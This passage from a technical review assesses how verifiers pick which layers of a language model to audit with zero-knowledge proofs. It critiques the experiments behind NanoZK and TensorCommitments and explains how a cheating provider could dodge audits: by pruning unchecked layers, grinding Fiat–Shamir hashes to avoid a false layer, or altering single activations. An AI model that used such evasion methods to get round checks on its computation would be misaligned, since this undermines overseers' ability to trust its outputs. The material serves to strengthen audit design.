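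The batch version in the table comes from a programming shortcut. PyTorch normally returns the sum of the gradients in a batch, and many programmers square that sum instead of squaring each gradient separately. If two prompts give derivatives of $+3$ and $-3$ for the same weight, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the sum is 0. On the digits task, the best penalty strength was orders of magnitude larger with this version than with exact values.

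Sampling tokens from the model fixes the problem on average. Each prompt's gradient then averages to zero over the possible tokens, so the product of the gradients from two different prompts also averages to zero. The squared sum over a batch therefore has the same average as the sum of the squares, although a single batch gives a noisier estimate. With tokens from real text, the gradients may not average to zero, and the error can remain.

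A ranking based on fewer prompts depends more on chance. Suppose the squared gradient length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of twice its mean. An estimate from eight prompts then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{8}$, or 71% of the true value, while 1,000 prompts reduce it to 6%. Layers whose scores differ by less than the standard error may be ranked in the wrong order, though using the same prompts for every layer cancels some of the error. Wang used 1,000 prompts to estimate the scores when testing whether they carry over to other texts.

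Scoring all the layers takes little computation compared with proving them. A gradient takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that precedes it, so scoring with 1,000 prompts takes about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as inference, so the scoring run is equivalent to about 60 to 75 full proofs. The provider needs to do it only once for each version of the model. Scoring also needs more memory than inference. Tenison and colleagues measured a peak of 387 megabytes for Fisher scoring on a small vision transformer, compared with 86 for inference.

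### Who can compute the score

Computing the scores requires gradients, and gradients require the weights, so anyone can score an open model such as Qwen2.5-32B but a verifier can't score a secret one. In Wang's threat model the auditor does not know the weights, yet NanoZK's selection procedure starts from a finished list of scores and includes no step for confirming them.

If the provider supplies the list, it can report low scores for the layers where it intends to cheat. A trusted third party with access to the weights could compute the scores instead, but it would have to confirm that those weights match $c_W$. The verifier might use scores from an open model with a similar design, but there is no published evidence that the ranking would apply to the provider's model.

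The provider could also prove its scores in zero knowledge, which might be affordable because it has to happen only once. Solberg's price is 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof. If proving a gradient costs three times as much as proving a forward pass, 1,000 prompts of that length would cost about $190. Sable proves only inference, so someone would first have to build a system that proves gradients at that price.

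### Coverage at half the budget

Wang's main test of the score uses importance coverage, the share of the total score that lies in the audit set:

$$C(S) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in S} I_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} I_\ell}.$$

Wang computed scores on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the smallest GPT-2 and two other openly published models, TinyLLaMA and Phi-2. The test then compares the highest-scoring half of the layers with a random half.

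| Model | Layers | Highest-scoring half | Random half, as reported | Random half, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 64.7% | 54.3% | 50% |
| TinyLLaMA | 22 | 86.0% | 79.3% | 50% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 62.4% | 50.6% | 50% |

Wang reports an average gain of 9.6 percentage points over random choice. But the $B$ layers with the highest scores always have the largest possible total score, so choosing by Fisher score could not have done worse than random choice on this measure. Any other list of positive numbers would also have produced a gain on its own total, unless all the numbers were equal. The gain shows only how uneven the scores are. In GPT-2, the average score in the upper half of the layers is 1.8 times the average in the lower half. The ratio is 1.7 in Phi-2 and 6.1 in TinyLLaMA.

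The random figures should be close to 50%. If the verifier picks $B$ of $L$ layers uniformly at random, each layer has a chance of $B/L$ of being in $S$, so the expected coverage is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(S)] = \frac{\sum_\ell (B/L)\, I_\ell}{\sum_\ell I_\ell} = \frac{B}{L},$$

whatever the scores are. GPT-2 and Phi-2 come reasonably close to this, but TinyLLaMA's 79.3% does not.

Chance could explain the TinyLLaMA figure of 79.3%, but not very well. In the workshop version, Wang describes the figure as an average over three uniformly random choices of 11 layers. No choice can cover more than 86.0%, so for the average to be 79.3%, each must cover at least $3 \times 79.3 - 2 \times 86.0 = 65.9\%$. Whenever one half of the layers covers at least 65.9%, the other half covers at most 34.1%, and a random draw is equally likely to pick either half. The chance that one draw reaches 65.9% is therefore at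 most one half, and the chance that all three do is at most one in eight.

The real chance is probably lower than one in eight. It gets close to that only if a single layer holds more than half of the total score and all three draws include it. Wang instead attributes the high scores to three layers, 0 to 2. A random half of 22 layers contains all three only 11% of the time.

The baseline may also be mistaken. One mode of NanoZK's selection procedure draws layers at random with probabilities proportional to their Fisher scores, and a baseline drawn that way would cover well over 50%. Wang does not explain the figure, and there is no evidence that Wang used that mode here. Replacing the random column with the expected 50% raises the average gain from 9.6 to 21 points, so the odd baseline makes the score look worse than it should by Wang's own measure.

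The workshop version also tests a pattern that checks every other layer of TinyLLaMA, which covers 68.6%. This result depends heavily on where the pattern starts, because checking the other 11 layers instead would cover only the remaining 31.4%.

If a provider adds noise to one layer picked at random, and the noise is equally strong whichever layer is picked, coverage usefully measures the share of the expected damage that falls on checked layers. It does not measure the chance of catching the provider. An audit of 11 of TinyLLaMA's 22 layers would catch this provider half the time, even with 86% coverage.

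Outside researchers cannot yet repeat the test using only the paper's materials. Wang promises to release the code when the conference proceedings appear, and the paper's list of model files does not include TinyLLaMA or Phi-2.

### Correlation with the effect of noise

A better test would compare the scores with an independent measurement. Wang added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the rise in the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Wang then ranked the layers by this rise and compared the result with their ranking by Fisher score, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

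| Standard deviation of the noise | $\rho$ in the main text | $\rho$ in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| 0.02 | not reported | 0.901 |
| 0.05 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.10 | not reported | 0.892 |

These strong correlations support using the score for this kind of damage, and the formula predicts them. Independent noise on every weight should shift the output by $s^2/2$ times the trace, and GPT-2's layers are all the same size, so NanoZK's score should rank the layers in the same order as the shift. The test shows that the small-change approximation still works at these noise levels. Wang also concludes that checking high-Fisher layers detects tampering more often than uniform sampling, but the experiment did not include an audit, measure a detection rate, or test deliberately chosen weight changes or a substituted layer.

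The appendix figures have a smaller problem. For $L$ layers without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_\ell \delta_\ell^2}{L(L^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the difference between the two ranks of layer $\ell$. With GPT-2's 12 layers this becomes $1 - \tfrac{1}{286}\sum\delta_\ell^2$, and the sum is always an even whole number. Sums of 24 and 32 give exactly the 0.916 and 0.888 of the main text. No even sum gives 0.872, 0.901 or 0.892. The closest possible values to 0.872, for example, are 0.874 and 0.867.

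The appendix does not name the model for this test. Its figures could be averages over several rounds of noise or come from a model with more layers, such as the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Wang warns against comparing measurements in the main text with those in the appendix because they come from different computers. The change of computer explains differences in timing, but a ranking of layers should hardly depend on the processor.

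The Fisher score can correlate highly with damage and still rank the most damaging layer too low to be verified. Suppose it puts the most damaging of 12 layers in fifth place and gets the order of the others right. A verifier with a budget of four layers would then leave out the most damaging one, even though the sum of the squared rank differences is only $4^2 + 4 \times 1^2 = 20$ and $\rho$ is 0.93, higher than any value Wang reports.

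### Whether the ranking holds for other prompts

The Fisher matrix averages over prompts, so a layer ranking computed on one kind of text may not hold for another. A verifier that scores layers on Wikipedia articles and then audits a coding assistant assumes that code would give a similar ranking.

In the main text, Wang compares layer rankings from WikiText-2, C4 (a large collection of web pages) and Pile-v2 (a mixture of many kinds of text). Wang calls the rankings stable, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but correlations at the low end of that range are too weak to support this. In a 12-layer model, the correlation would still be 0.62 if the highest-scoring layer on one text dropped to eleventh on another and the rest kept their order.

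The results in the appendix are more favourable. Wang estimated the scores on 1,000 WikiText-2 prompts and compared them with scores on other texts. The correlation was 0.881 for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and 0.792 for Python code. Wang reports the correlation for ordinary language as above 0.88 and takes this as a reason to use WikiText-2 scores by default. The 0.55 may have come from Pile-v2, which the appendix does not use. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, a verifier would do better to compute scores on prompts like those its clients send.

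A ranking can also change between samples of the same kind of data. Tenison and colleagues studied which layers of a pre-trained image network to retrain when a small device, such as a phone, adapts it to new pictures. When they used Fisher scores to select layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, for retraining on photographs of dog breeds, the selection changed with the random batch of images and with the number of gradient passes they ran before measuring the scores. The accuracy after retraining varied considerably as a result. They propose replacing Fisher scores with AdaBet, which needs no gradients, so they had an interest in finding faults with Fisher scores.

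Their result is a reason for caution about small samples more than a direct test of NanoZK's score. They used batches of eight images, whereas Wang used 1,000 prompts. They also used a different formula, which squares the product of each activation and its gradient and doesn't use the gradients of the weights. They computed the gradients from labels that the network had not yet learned to predict, which is when dataset labels are furthest from the model's own predictions.

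The comparison with AdaBet also has a different purpose from verification, since it measures how well the selected layers learn a new task. On a vision transformer, retraining the layers with the highest Fisher scores gave an average accuracy of only 29% over four datasets, compared with 89% for AdaBet's selection. On three convolutional networks, an older type of image model, the averages were closer, at 70% and 72%. A provider that tampers with a layer may do great damage to the output even if that layer is a poor choice for retraining.

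The instability between batches is easy to test for in a language model. The verifier, or whoever computes the scores, can split the prompts into two random halves, rank the layers on each half, and count how many layers are in the top $B$ both times. Wang reports a close equivalent, a correlation for held-out WikiText-2 text, but a correlation over all the layers doesn't show whether the same layers would be chosen for the audit set.

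## Spectral, curvature and perturbation scores

A Fisher ranking can change with the choice of prompts. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by scoring layers from their weights alone. In this system, the provider commits to every layer's activations, and the verifier recomputes a sample of them in the layers it selects. The verifier needs the weights for this recomputation, so it can also compute the scores itself instead of trusting the provider's list.

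Their score comes from research on compressing neural networks, where people also need to know which layers they can alter without harming the output. Researchers in that field have developed several other scores that a verifier could use.

| Score | Needed besides the weights | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tail exponent | nothing | how unevenly a layer amplifies different inputs |
| Fisher information | prompts and gradients | shift in the output probabilities after a small change of weights |
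| Hessian trace | text and second derivatives | rise in prediction error after a small change of weights |
| Perturbation test | prompts and extra forward passes for every layer | effect of one particular change to the layer |
| Block influence | prompts and one forward pass for each | how much the layer changes its input |

### The heavy-tail score

A weight matrix $W$ amplifies some inputs more than others. An input along an eigenvector of $W^\top W$ with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ comes out $\sqrt{\Lambda}$ times as long. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers, these eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training usually makes some of them much larger than the rest, which gives their distribution a heavy tail.

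Baser and colleagues assume that the largest eigenvalues follow a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size $\Lambda$ is proportional to $\Lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. To estimate it, they sort the $d$ eigenvalues from smallest to largest and apply the Hill estimator to the top $\chi$ of them:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{\chi}{\sum_{r=1}^{\chi} \ln\left(\Lambda_{d-r+1}/\Lambda_{d-\chi}\right)}.$$

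Here $\Lambda_{d-\chi}$ is the largest eigenvalue outside the tail. Under a power law, the logarithm of the ratio of a tail eigenvalue to $\Lambda_{d-\chi}$ averages $1/(\alpha-1)$. The estimator therefore adds 1 to the reciprocal of the average logarithm.

The benefit of checking layer $i$, which has $P_i$ parameters, is then

$$\nu_i = \frac{\hat\alpha_{\max}-\hat\alpha_i}{\hat\alpha_{\max}-\hat\alpha_{\min}}\cdot\frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

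The first factor is 1 for the layer with the heaviest tail and 0 for the layer with the lightest. The second is the layer's share of the parameters. In the following example, each layer has three eigenvalues in its tail and a threshold of 1.

| Layer | Tail eigenvalues | $\hat\alpha$ | Share of parameters | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 1.72 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2, 4 | 2.21 | 50% | 0.35 |
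| 3 | 1.2, 1.5, 2 | 3.34 | 25% | 0 |

Layer 2 has the largest benefit because it is twice as big as layer 1. But Baser and colleagues favour layers with a high benefit relative to the effort of checking them, and suggest measuring that effort by the number of parameters. Dividing by the number of parameters cancels out the layer's size, so layer 1 comes first. Layer 3 has no benefit only because its exponent is the highest of the three.

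The estimate depends on where the tail begins. If only the eigenvalue 8 counts as the tail of layer 1, the threshold rises to 4 and $\hat\alpha$ rises from 1.72 to 2.44.

Multiplying a matrix by 10 multiplies all its eigenvalues by 100 and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it doesn't affect $\hat\alpha$. A provider with secret weights could manipulate the Fisher score by rescaling the value and output matrices, but couldn't manipulate this score that way. But the score also ignores real differences in scale. If the matrices that produce a layer's result were a thousand times smaller, the layer would add almost nothing to its input, yet its exponent would be the same. The exponent alone can't establish how much a layer affects the output, so the case for using it depends on experiments.

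### From pruning to verification

The score comes from *AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for pruning, or setting some of a network's weights to zero. The method is based on heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, a partly empirical theory that attributes heavy tails to the correlations a network learns in training. On this theory, a layer with a light tail is closer to its random starting state, so pruning it removes less of what the network has learned. *AlphaPruning* averages the exponent over each layer's matrices and removes more weights from layers with higher averages. Baser and colleagues have the verifier first check the layers that this method would prune least.

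Lu and colleagues compared several scores by removing 70% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each score determined how much to prune each layer, and a standard method, either Wanda or SparseGPT, selected the individual weights to remove. Before pruning, the model had a perplexity of 5.68.

| Score used to divide the pruning among layers | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
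|---|---|---|
| none (every layer pruned equally) | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| sum of the eigenvalues | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| largest eigenvalue | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| entropy of the eigenvalues | 41.15 | 22.02 |
| stable rank (sum divided by largest) | 41.24 | 24.91 |
| exponent times logarithm of the largest eigenvalue | 27.60 | 20.02 |
| heavy-tail exponent | 23.86 | 18.54 |
| unusually large activations (OWL) | 24.57 | 19.49 |

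The exponent gave the best results with both methods, but it was only slightly better than OWL, an earlier method that needs prompts to find layers with unusually large activations. Using the largest eigenvalue to decide how much to prune each layer did more harm than using no score and pruning all layers equally.

These results support the exponent as a guide to which layers can lose many weights, but they are weaker evidence about other changes. Lu and colleagues found that the ranking should be reversed for low-rank approximation, which replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones, keeping the directions with the largest eigenvalues and dropping the others. For example, keeping only the largest eigenvalue loses 20% of the total if the eigenvalues are 16, 2, 1 and 1, but 70% if they are 6, 5, 5 and 4. The first matrix has the heavier tail and is easier to compress this way. On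 LLaMA-7B, low-rank approximation worked better when Lu and colleagues compressed the heavy-tailed layers more.

A layer can therefore be robust to one kind of change and sensitive to another. This matters to a verifier because a provider could save computation with either pruning or low-rank approximation.

### Scores that use data

Mixed-precision quantisation gives sensitive layers more bits per weight. HAWQ (2019) identifies these layers using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's prediction error. In a trained network, the average gradient is close to zero, so a small change $d$ in the weights raises the error by about $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$. This is the Fisher formula with a different matrix. The two matrices are equal if the text follows the model's own probabilities, but can differ on real text. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which cancel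 positive ones in its trace.

HAWQ ranks layers by the largest eigenvalue. Later methods often use the trace, which one can estimate without computing the whole matrix. If the entries of a vector $v$ are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, then $v^\top H v$ averages to the trace. For

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

the vector $(1,1)$ gives 7 and $(1,-1)$ gives 3. Their average is 5, which is the trace.

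The Fisher-based score for coarser quantisation, $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$, uses the rounding step $\Delta$ to estimate the size of the errors. A verifier with the weights can instead round them, measure the Euclidean norm $r$ of the change in each layer, and rank the layers by $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights in the layer. A layer with a trace per weight of 0.02 and $r^2 = 1$ would then rank above one with a trace per weight of 0.04 and $r^2 = 0.25$.

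A perturbation test is a more direct method, in which the tester changes one layer, runs the model again and measures how far the output has moved. Wang's noise experiment on GPT-2 was a test of this kind. The method also works for large changes, so it can measure what happens if the provider skips a layer or replaces it with an approximation that needs less compute. The result applies only to the change tested, though, and testing layers one at a time can miss changes that do more harm together.

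Perturbation scoring also takes more computation than Fisher scoring. Altering each of 64 layers in turn on 1,000 prompts requires 64,000 runs. The activations before the altered layer stay the same, so the tester can store them and rerun only the remaining layers. This reduces the work to the equivalent of about 32,500 full forward passes, plus 1,000 for the intact model. Fisher scoring with the same number of prompts takes the equivalent of about 3,000.

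Block influence needs only the intact runs. ShortGPT, a method from 2024 for deleting whole layers, compares the activations $h_{\ell-1}$ entering a layer with the activations $h_\ell$ leaving it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}^\top h_\ell}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|\,\|h_\ell\|}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. If a layer turns $(3,4)$ into $(4,3)$, the cosine is $24/25$ and the influence is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$. A low score suggests that a provider could skip the layer with little effect, although a small change of direction can matter if later layers depend on it. The score doesn't limit the harm from tampering, because a layer that normally adds almost nothing could add something large after its weights change.

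### Whether the rankings agree

Few studies compare these rankings on the same model. In the most favourable result, Wang found that Fisher scores closely matched the damage from noise, as the Fisher formula predicts for small changes.

Lu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-7B, the heavy-tail exponent and the stable rank are both low in early layers and higher in deep layers. But pruning with Wanda gave a perplexity of 41.24 when based on stable rank, compared with 23.86 when based on the exponent. The difference may come partly from the sizes of the scores, since the pruning rule uses both their size and their order.

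AdaBet, the retraining score of Tenison and colleagues, counts loops in the shape that a layer's activations form across a batch of inputs. In a 2025 comparison on VGG16, its ranking of layers varied less from batch to batch than the Fisher ranking did, so the two scores must sometimes have chosen different layers.

No published study seems to compare Fisher scores and heavy-tail exponents on the same language model. Indirect evidence suggests some agreement. Wang attributes TinyLLaMA's high coverage to layers 0 to 2, and Lu and colleagues report that early layers usually have heavier tails. It would be easy to compute both scores on an open model and count the layers that appear in both top groups. If each score selects four of 12 layers, unrelated rankings would share about 1.3 layers on average.

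### The attack coverage experiment

Baser and colleagues tested their score with 1,000 simulated attacks on each model, using 10 prompts and 100 random seeds. Each attack added noise to a random half of the layers, and only attacks that changed the output token counted. They defined an audit set's coverage as the average share of the altered layers it contained, whereas Wang's importance coverage is a share of the total score. Baser and colleagues found that, when the same optimisation procedure chose the layers for every score, the heavy-tail score raised median coverage by up to 75% over the alternative scores, with larger gains on larger models.

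This result is hard to interpret because the altered layers were chosen at random. If the audit set contains $B$ of $L$ layers and every attack counts, each altered layer has a $B/L$ chance of being in the audit set, so the expected coverage is $B/L$ for any choice of $B$ layers. The median coverage is also the same for every choice. A good score could gain an advantage only because the experiment leaves out attacks that did not change the output.

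To see how large that advantage could be, let $q$ be the chance that an attack changes the output, and $q_\ell$ the chance that it does so when layer $\ell$ is among the altered ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\ell \text{ altered} \mid \text{output changed}) = \frac12\cdot\frac{q_\ell}{q}.$$

If nearly all attacks change the output, the share of successful attacks that altered a given layer stays close to one half for every layer, and all scores should perform about equally well. To cover 75% more than a random choice of layers would on average, the selected layers would have to be among the altered ones in 87.5% of the successful attacks. An attack that included a typical selected layer would then have to succeed seven times as often as one that left it out. That is possible if the noise is weak and a few layers are decisive. The description of the experiment doesn't give the share of attempts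 that changed the output, which would help to show whether this was the case.

The gain may also have arisen because the alternative score was worse than random choice. If the layers differ in size, one score may have selected more layers than another for the same parameter budget. The median can also be misleading. When three layers are checked and an attack alters half of the network, the attack is as likely to hit at most one of the three as it is to hit at least two. Chance can therefore decide whether the median is one layer or two, and a median of two doubles the measured coverage.

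A second test by Baser and colleagues varied the number of verifiers, each of which could check at most 1% of the layers. They report 80% coverage with 21 verifiers on OPT-125M and with 36 on LLaMA2-70B. If the attacks altered half the layers, 21 verifiers could check at most 21% of all layers, or 42% of the altered ones, and 36 verifiers could check at most 72% of the altered ones. Both limits are below 80%, so the second test must have used a different attack or measured the budget differently.

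Coverage is also a poor substitute for detection when so many layers are altered, because the verifier needs to find only one of them. If a provider alters a random 20 of 40 layers, an audit of any four layers misses all of them with probability

$$\frac{20\cdot19\cdot18\cdot17}{40\cdot39\cdot38\cdot37} \approx 0.053.$$

If the check detects every altered layer it is run on, the audit catches this provider about 95% of the time, whichever score is used to select the four layers. The selection matters much more when the provider alters only a few layers, and a real provider could choose those layers deliberately.

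### The layers that a provider would cheapen

A company that compresses its model looks for layers it can run more cheaply with little loss of quality. A provider secretly trying to save money would look for the same layers, and a verifier that follows a sensitivity score checks them last. If the model is open, the provider can also compute the ranking that the verifier uses.

Lu and colleagues found that removing 70% of the weights from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 made it generate text 2.3 times as fast on an ordinary processor, which saves about 57% of the time. Suppose the verifier checks half of the layers and the provider prunes only the others. If all layers take equally long and speed up equally, the model needs $0.5 + 0.5/2.3 = 0.72$ of its usual time, a saving of 28%. If the verifier can check only one layer in 64, the provider can prune the other 63 and save about 56%.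 With such a small budget, even a perfect ranking would hardly reduce what the provider can save.

Baser and colleagues reply that they want to catch changes that alter the output. They do not count it as a failure if a provider reduces the computation in a layer and the client still receives the same answer, although they accept that this may violate a stricter standard of computational integrity. If the score works, the unchecked layers are those where cheating does the least harm.

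Importance coverage roughly measures how little the client loses. If the provider adds small, equally strong noise to every unchecked layer, the noise causes a share $1-C(S)$ of the damage that noise on all layers would cause. With half of the layers checked, this share is 14% for TinyLLaMA but 35% for GPT-2. The share grows as the budget shrinks, so the reply is weakest when the verifier can check very little.

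Baser and colleagues also simulated a provider that knew the audit set and altered only layers outside it. The verifier missed every alteration, but only 3.98% of them changed the output. A provider that added such noise on every request could still change about one answer in 25. The result supports their reply for the noise they tested, but they did not test changes chosen to do the most harm.

A small average loss can also hide a larger loss on particular tasks. Lu and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights and then briefly retrained the model. Its perplexity rose only from 5.68 to 6.79, but its average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 60.1% to 55.6%. They pruned every layer, so a provider that pruned only the unchecked layers might do less harm. Even if the answers stay the same, the client has paid for computation that the provider didn't do. The change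 also matters to an auditor who must confirm that the provider runs an approved model.

Whether the provider can save money and still avoid the audit also depends on how it cheats. The layers it can prune with the least damage to the model have light tails, so a verifier that selects layers by the heavy-tail score leaves them unchecked. Low-rank approximation does the least damage in heavy-tailed layers, which the verifier checks first. Baser and colleagues report detecting 92% of low-rank substitutions, 99% of skipped layers and 90% of cases where the provider secretly used 4-bit arithmetic. These rates depend on which layers the simulated provider altered. If it knew a fixed audit set in advance and left those layers intact, the verifier would detect none of these cheats.

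## Random selection against a provider that knows the rule

A fixed audit set works only while the provider doesn't know it. Keeping the set secret helps only briefly, because the provider normally makes proofs just for the chosen layers and so learns the set at the first audit. Wang recommends selecting layers by Fisher score only if the provider doesn't know the selection rule, or if the client accepts that an audit will catch tampering only some of the time. If the provider knows the rule, the verifier must choose layers at random to catch tampering even some of the time.

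### Detection under uniform choice

A layer is false if its layer relation does not hold. If one of the $L$ layers is false and the verifier checks a uniformly random set of $B$ layers, it catches the provider with probability $B/L$. For 4 layers out of 32, this is 12.5%.

If $m$ layers are false, the verifier misses them only when all the layers it checks come from the other $L-m$. The detection probability is therefore

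$$P(m) = 1 - \binom{L-m}{B}\bigg/\binom{L}{B}.$$

A provider that keeps cheating faces a new draw at every audit. If one layer is false each time, the chance of catching the provider at least once in $r$ audits is

$$1 - \left(1-\frac{B}{L}\right)^r.$$

The table gives both results for 4 checks in a 32-layer model.

| False layers | Detection in one audit | Audits needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
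| 1 | 12.5% | 35 |
| 2 | 23.8% | 17 |
| 4 | 43.1% | 9 |
| 8 | 70.5% | 4 |
| 16 | 94.9% | 2 |

The last column applies only if the tampering persists. If the provider alters a single answer and then behaves honestly, the verifier has a single 12.5% chance of catching it, and auditing later answers doesn't help.

Random selection works much better against a provider that wants to save money than against one that wants to change an answer. To make a layer relation true, the provider has to do that layer's computation, so large savings require many layers with false relations. In the earlier example, a provider that knew the audit set could prune 63 of 64 layers undetected. If the verifier picks its one layer at random, it catches this provider 98% of the time. But a provider that only wants to change the answer needs one false relation. It can alter the activations at that layer and run the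 rest of the promised model correctly.

### Choosing after the provider has committed

These figures assume that the provider commits to its activations before it can predict the draw. Wang suggests deriving $S$ from a hash of the published boundary commitments, using the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. This is unsafe for a small audit because the provider can compute the hash privately and, if $S$ contains a false layer, change one of the random numbers $r_\ell$ in the commitments to get a different $S$.

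With one false layer and 4 checks out of 32, the provider needs 1.14 attempts on average to find a set that misses it. With 16 false layers it needs about 20. With 28 false layers, only one of the 35,960 possible sets avoids them all. At the roughly 192 microseconds per hash that Wang reports, 35,960 attempts with one hash each would take about seven seconds. The heuristic is safe for ordinary proofs because a cheating prover would need too many attempts to be practical.

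Song's proposed nonce, meant to guard against stored replies, doesn't solve this problem because the provider receives it with the request and can include it in every attempt. Baser and colleagues instead have the verifier select layers using fresh randomness after the provider has published its commitment. An auditor could also use the next number from a public random source, as long as the provider commits before that number is published.

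### Mixing the high-score set with a random one

Uniform choice ignores any knowledge of which layers matter most. To use that knowledge without leaving some layers permanently unchecked, Baser and colleagues combine the two methods. With probability $g$, the verifier checks the set with the highest total heavy-tail benefit that its budget allows. Otherwise it draws a random set that the budget allows. If the random draw includes layer $\ell$ with probability $c_\ell$, the total chance of checking that layer is

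$$p_\ell = g\,\mathbf{1}[\ell \in S_{\text{high}}] + (1-g)\,c_\ell \;\ge\; (1-g)\,c.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\ell \in S_{\text{high}}]$ is 1 for layers in the high-score set and 0 for the others, and $c$ is the smallest of the $c_\ell$. The lower bound holds even if the provider knows the scores, the budget and $g$, as long as it can't predict the draw.

With 4 checks among 32 layers, a uniform draw gives $c = 12.5\%$. If $g = 0.5$, the verifier checks each high-score layer 56.25% of the time and each other layer 6.25% of the time. It then needs 72 audits to have a 99% chance of catching persistent tampering in one of those other layers, compared with 35 under a uniform draw.

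The random draw that Baser and colleagues use can have a much lower $c$. Each of their verifiers checks one run of consecutive layers, and every allocation within the budgets is equally likely, including those that leave some or all of the budget unused. A single verifier with a budget of four layers has 123 options: 29 runs of four layers, 30 of three, 31 of two, 32 single layers, and no check at all. Only four of these include the first layer, so $c$ is 3.3%. Layers near the middle appear in ten options, or 8.1%.

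This is easy to improve because the proof of the lower bound works for any random draw within the budget. The verifier could raise $c$ to 12.5% by dividing the 32 layers into eight blocks of four and picking one block at random. Even with the original draw, four verifiers that check one layer each give a $c$ of 12.1%.

Checking blocks is weaker against several false layers, though. A provider that falsifies all four layers of one block is caught only if the verifier picks that block, so the detection probability is still 12.5%. Drawing four layers separately would catch it 43.1% of the time.

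### Sampling entries inside a layer

In NanoZK, the proof for a selected layer covers all of that layer's computation. Baser and colleagues have the verifier recompute only $k$ randomly chosen activations, or entries, in each selected layer. This requires less computation but gives the provider a second way to escape. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the share of entries in layer $\ell$ whose error exceeds the verifier's tolerance. Their bound is

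$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le 1 - p_\ell\left[1-(1-\rho_\ell)^k\right] + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the negligible chance of defeating the cryptography. The verifier must select the false layer, and then at least one of the $k$ samples must land on a wrong entry.

Suppose the verifier selects layer $\ell$ with probability $p_\ell = 12.5\%$ and 1% of the layer's entries are wrong. With 100 samples, the verifier finds an error in 63.4% of the audits that include the layer, so the overall detection probability is 7.9%. With 300 samples it is 11.9%. More samples can't raise it above 12.5%, because they don't help when the verifier doesn't select the layer.

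The provider can also make detection less likely by changing fewer entries in a layer's output. For 128 tokens and a width of 768, that output has 98,304 entries. Suppose the verifier selects the altered layer and checks 300 randomly sampled entries. It finds an error 90.5% of the time if the provider altered all the entries of one token, but only 0.3% of the time if the provider altered a single entry. The provider could make that entry very large, and the later layers would spread its effect even though they are computed correctly.

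The verifier needs some tolerance because its floating-point results may differ slightly from an honest provider's. A provider that keeps every error within this tolerance has $\rho_\ell = 0$, so no number of samples will expose it. The bound also assumes that all verifiers are honest. If 20% are dishonest and the layers are assigned at random, the effective $p_\ell$ falls from 12.5% to 10%.

### A test against a provider that knows the policy

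Baser and colleagues' figure of 3.98% for a fixed audit set comes from a test of five values of $g$. The simulated provider knew the scores, the budgets and $g$, but not the outcome of the draw.

| $g$ | All alterations missed | Missed and output changed | Share of missed alterations that changed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.82% | 10.62% | 53.6% |
| 0.25 | 22.86% | 6.80% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 35.12% | 5.38% | 15.3% |
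| 0.75 | 62.70% | 4.16% | 6.63% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.98% | 3.98% |

As $g$ rises, the verifier misses more alterations, but fewer of the missed ones change the output. If only changed answers matter, the fixed high-score set looks best, even though the provider is never caught.

This conclusion depends heavily on the simulated attacks. At $g=0$ the provider attacked the layers with the greatest effect, and at $g=1$ it attacked layers outside the high-score set, so the fall from 10.62% to 3.98% reflects a change in the attack as well as in the audit.

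The rows in between don't show how well the mixture performs against a provider that prioritizes evasion. A provider that only alters layers outside the high-score set escapes whenever the verifier checks that set, so it escapes at least a fraction $g$ of the time. The verifier should therefore miss at least 50% of this provider's alterations at $g=0.5$ and at least 75% at $g=0.75$, but the table gives 35.12% and 62.70%. The simulated provider must have attacked high-score layers in some of these trials.

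The alterations were probably also too small to represent a provider that wants to do harm. The attack model behind the test adds noise to a layer's weights but limits the noise so that the largest activations in the final layer hardly change. This limit is meant to evade TOPLOC, a rival system that checks only those activations. A provider that doesn't have to evade TOPLOC could make larger changes.

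If the alterations were large enough, nearly every missed one would change the output, and the rate of harmful misses would approach the rate of all misses, which is 19.82% for the random audit and 100% for the fixed set. If the miss rates stay the same and the random audit's harmful misses stay at 10.62%, the fixed set has a lower rate of harmful misses only while fewer than 10.62% of the alterations outside it change the output. Baser and colleagues describe the results as evidence about this family of attacks, not as proof against every provider that adapts to the policy.

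The 19.82% is also unlikely to apply to a small audit. The verifier would have to check a single false layer in at least 80% of audits to catch it 80% of the time, so either the budget was large or each attack altered several layers.

### Choosing the probabilities when some layers matter more

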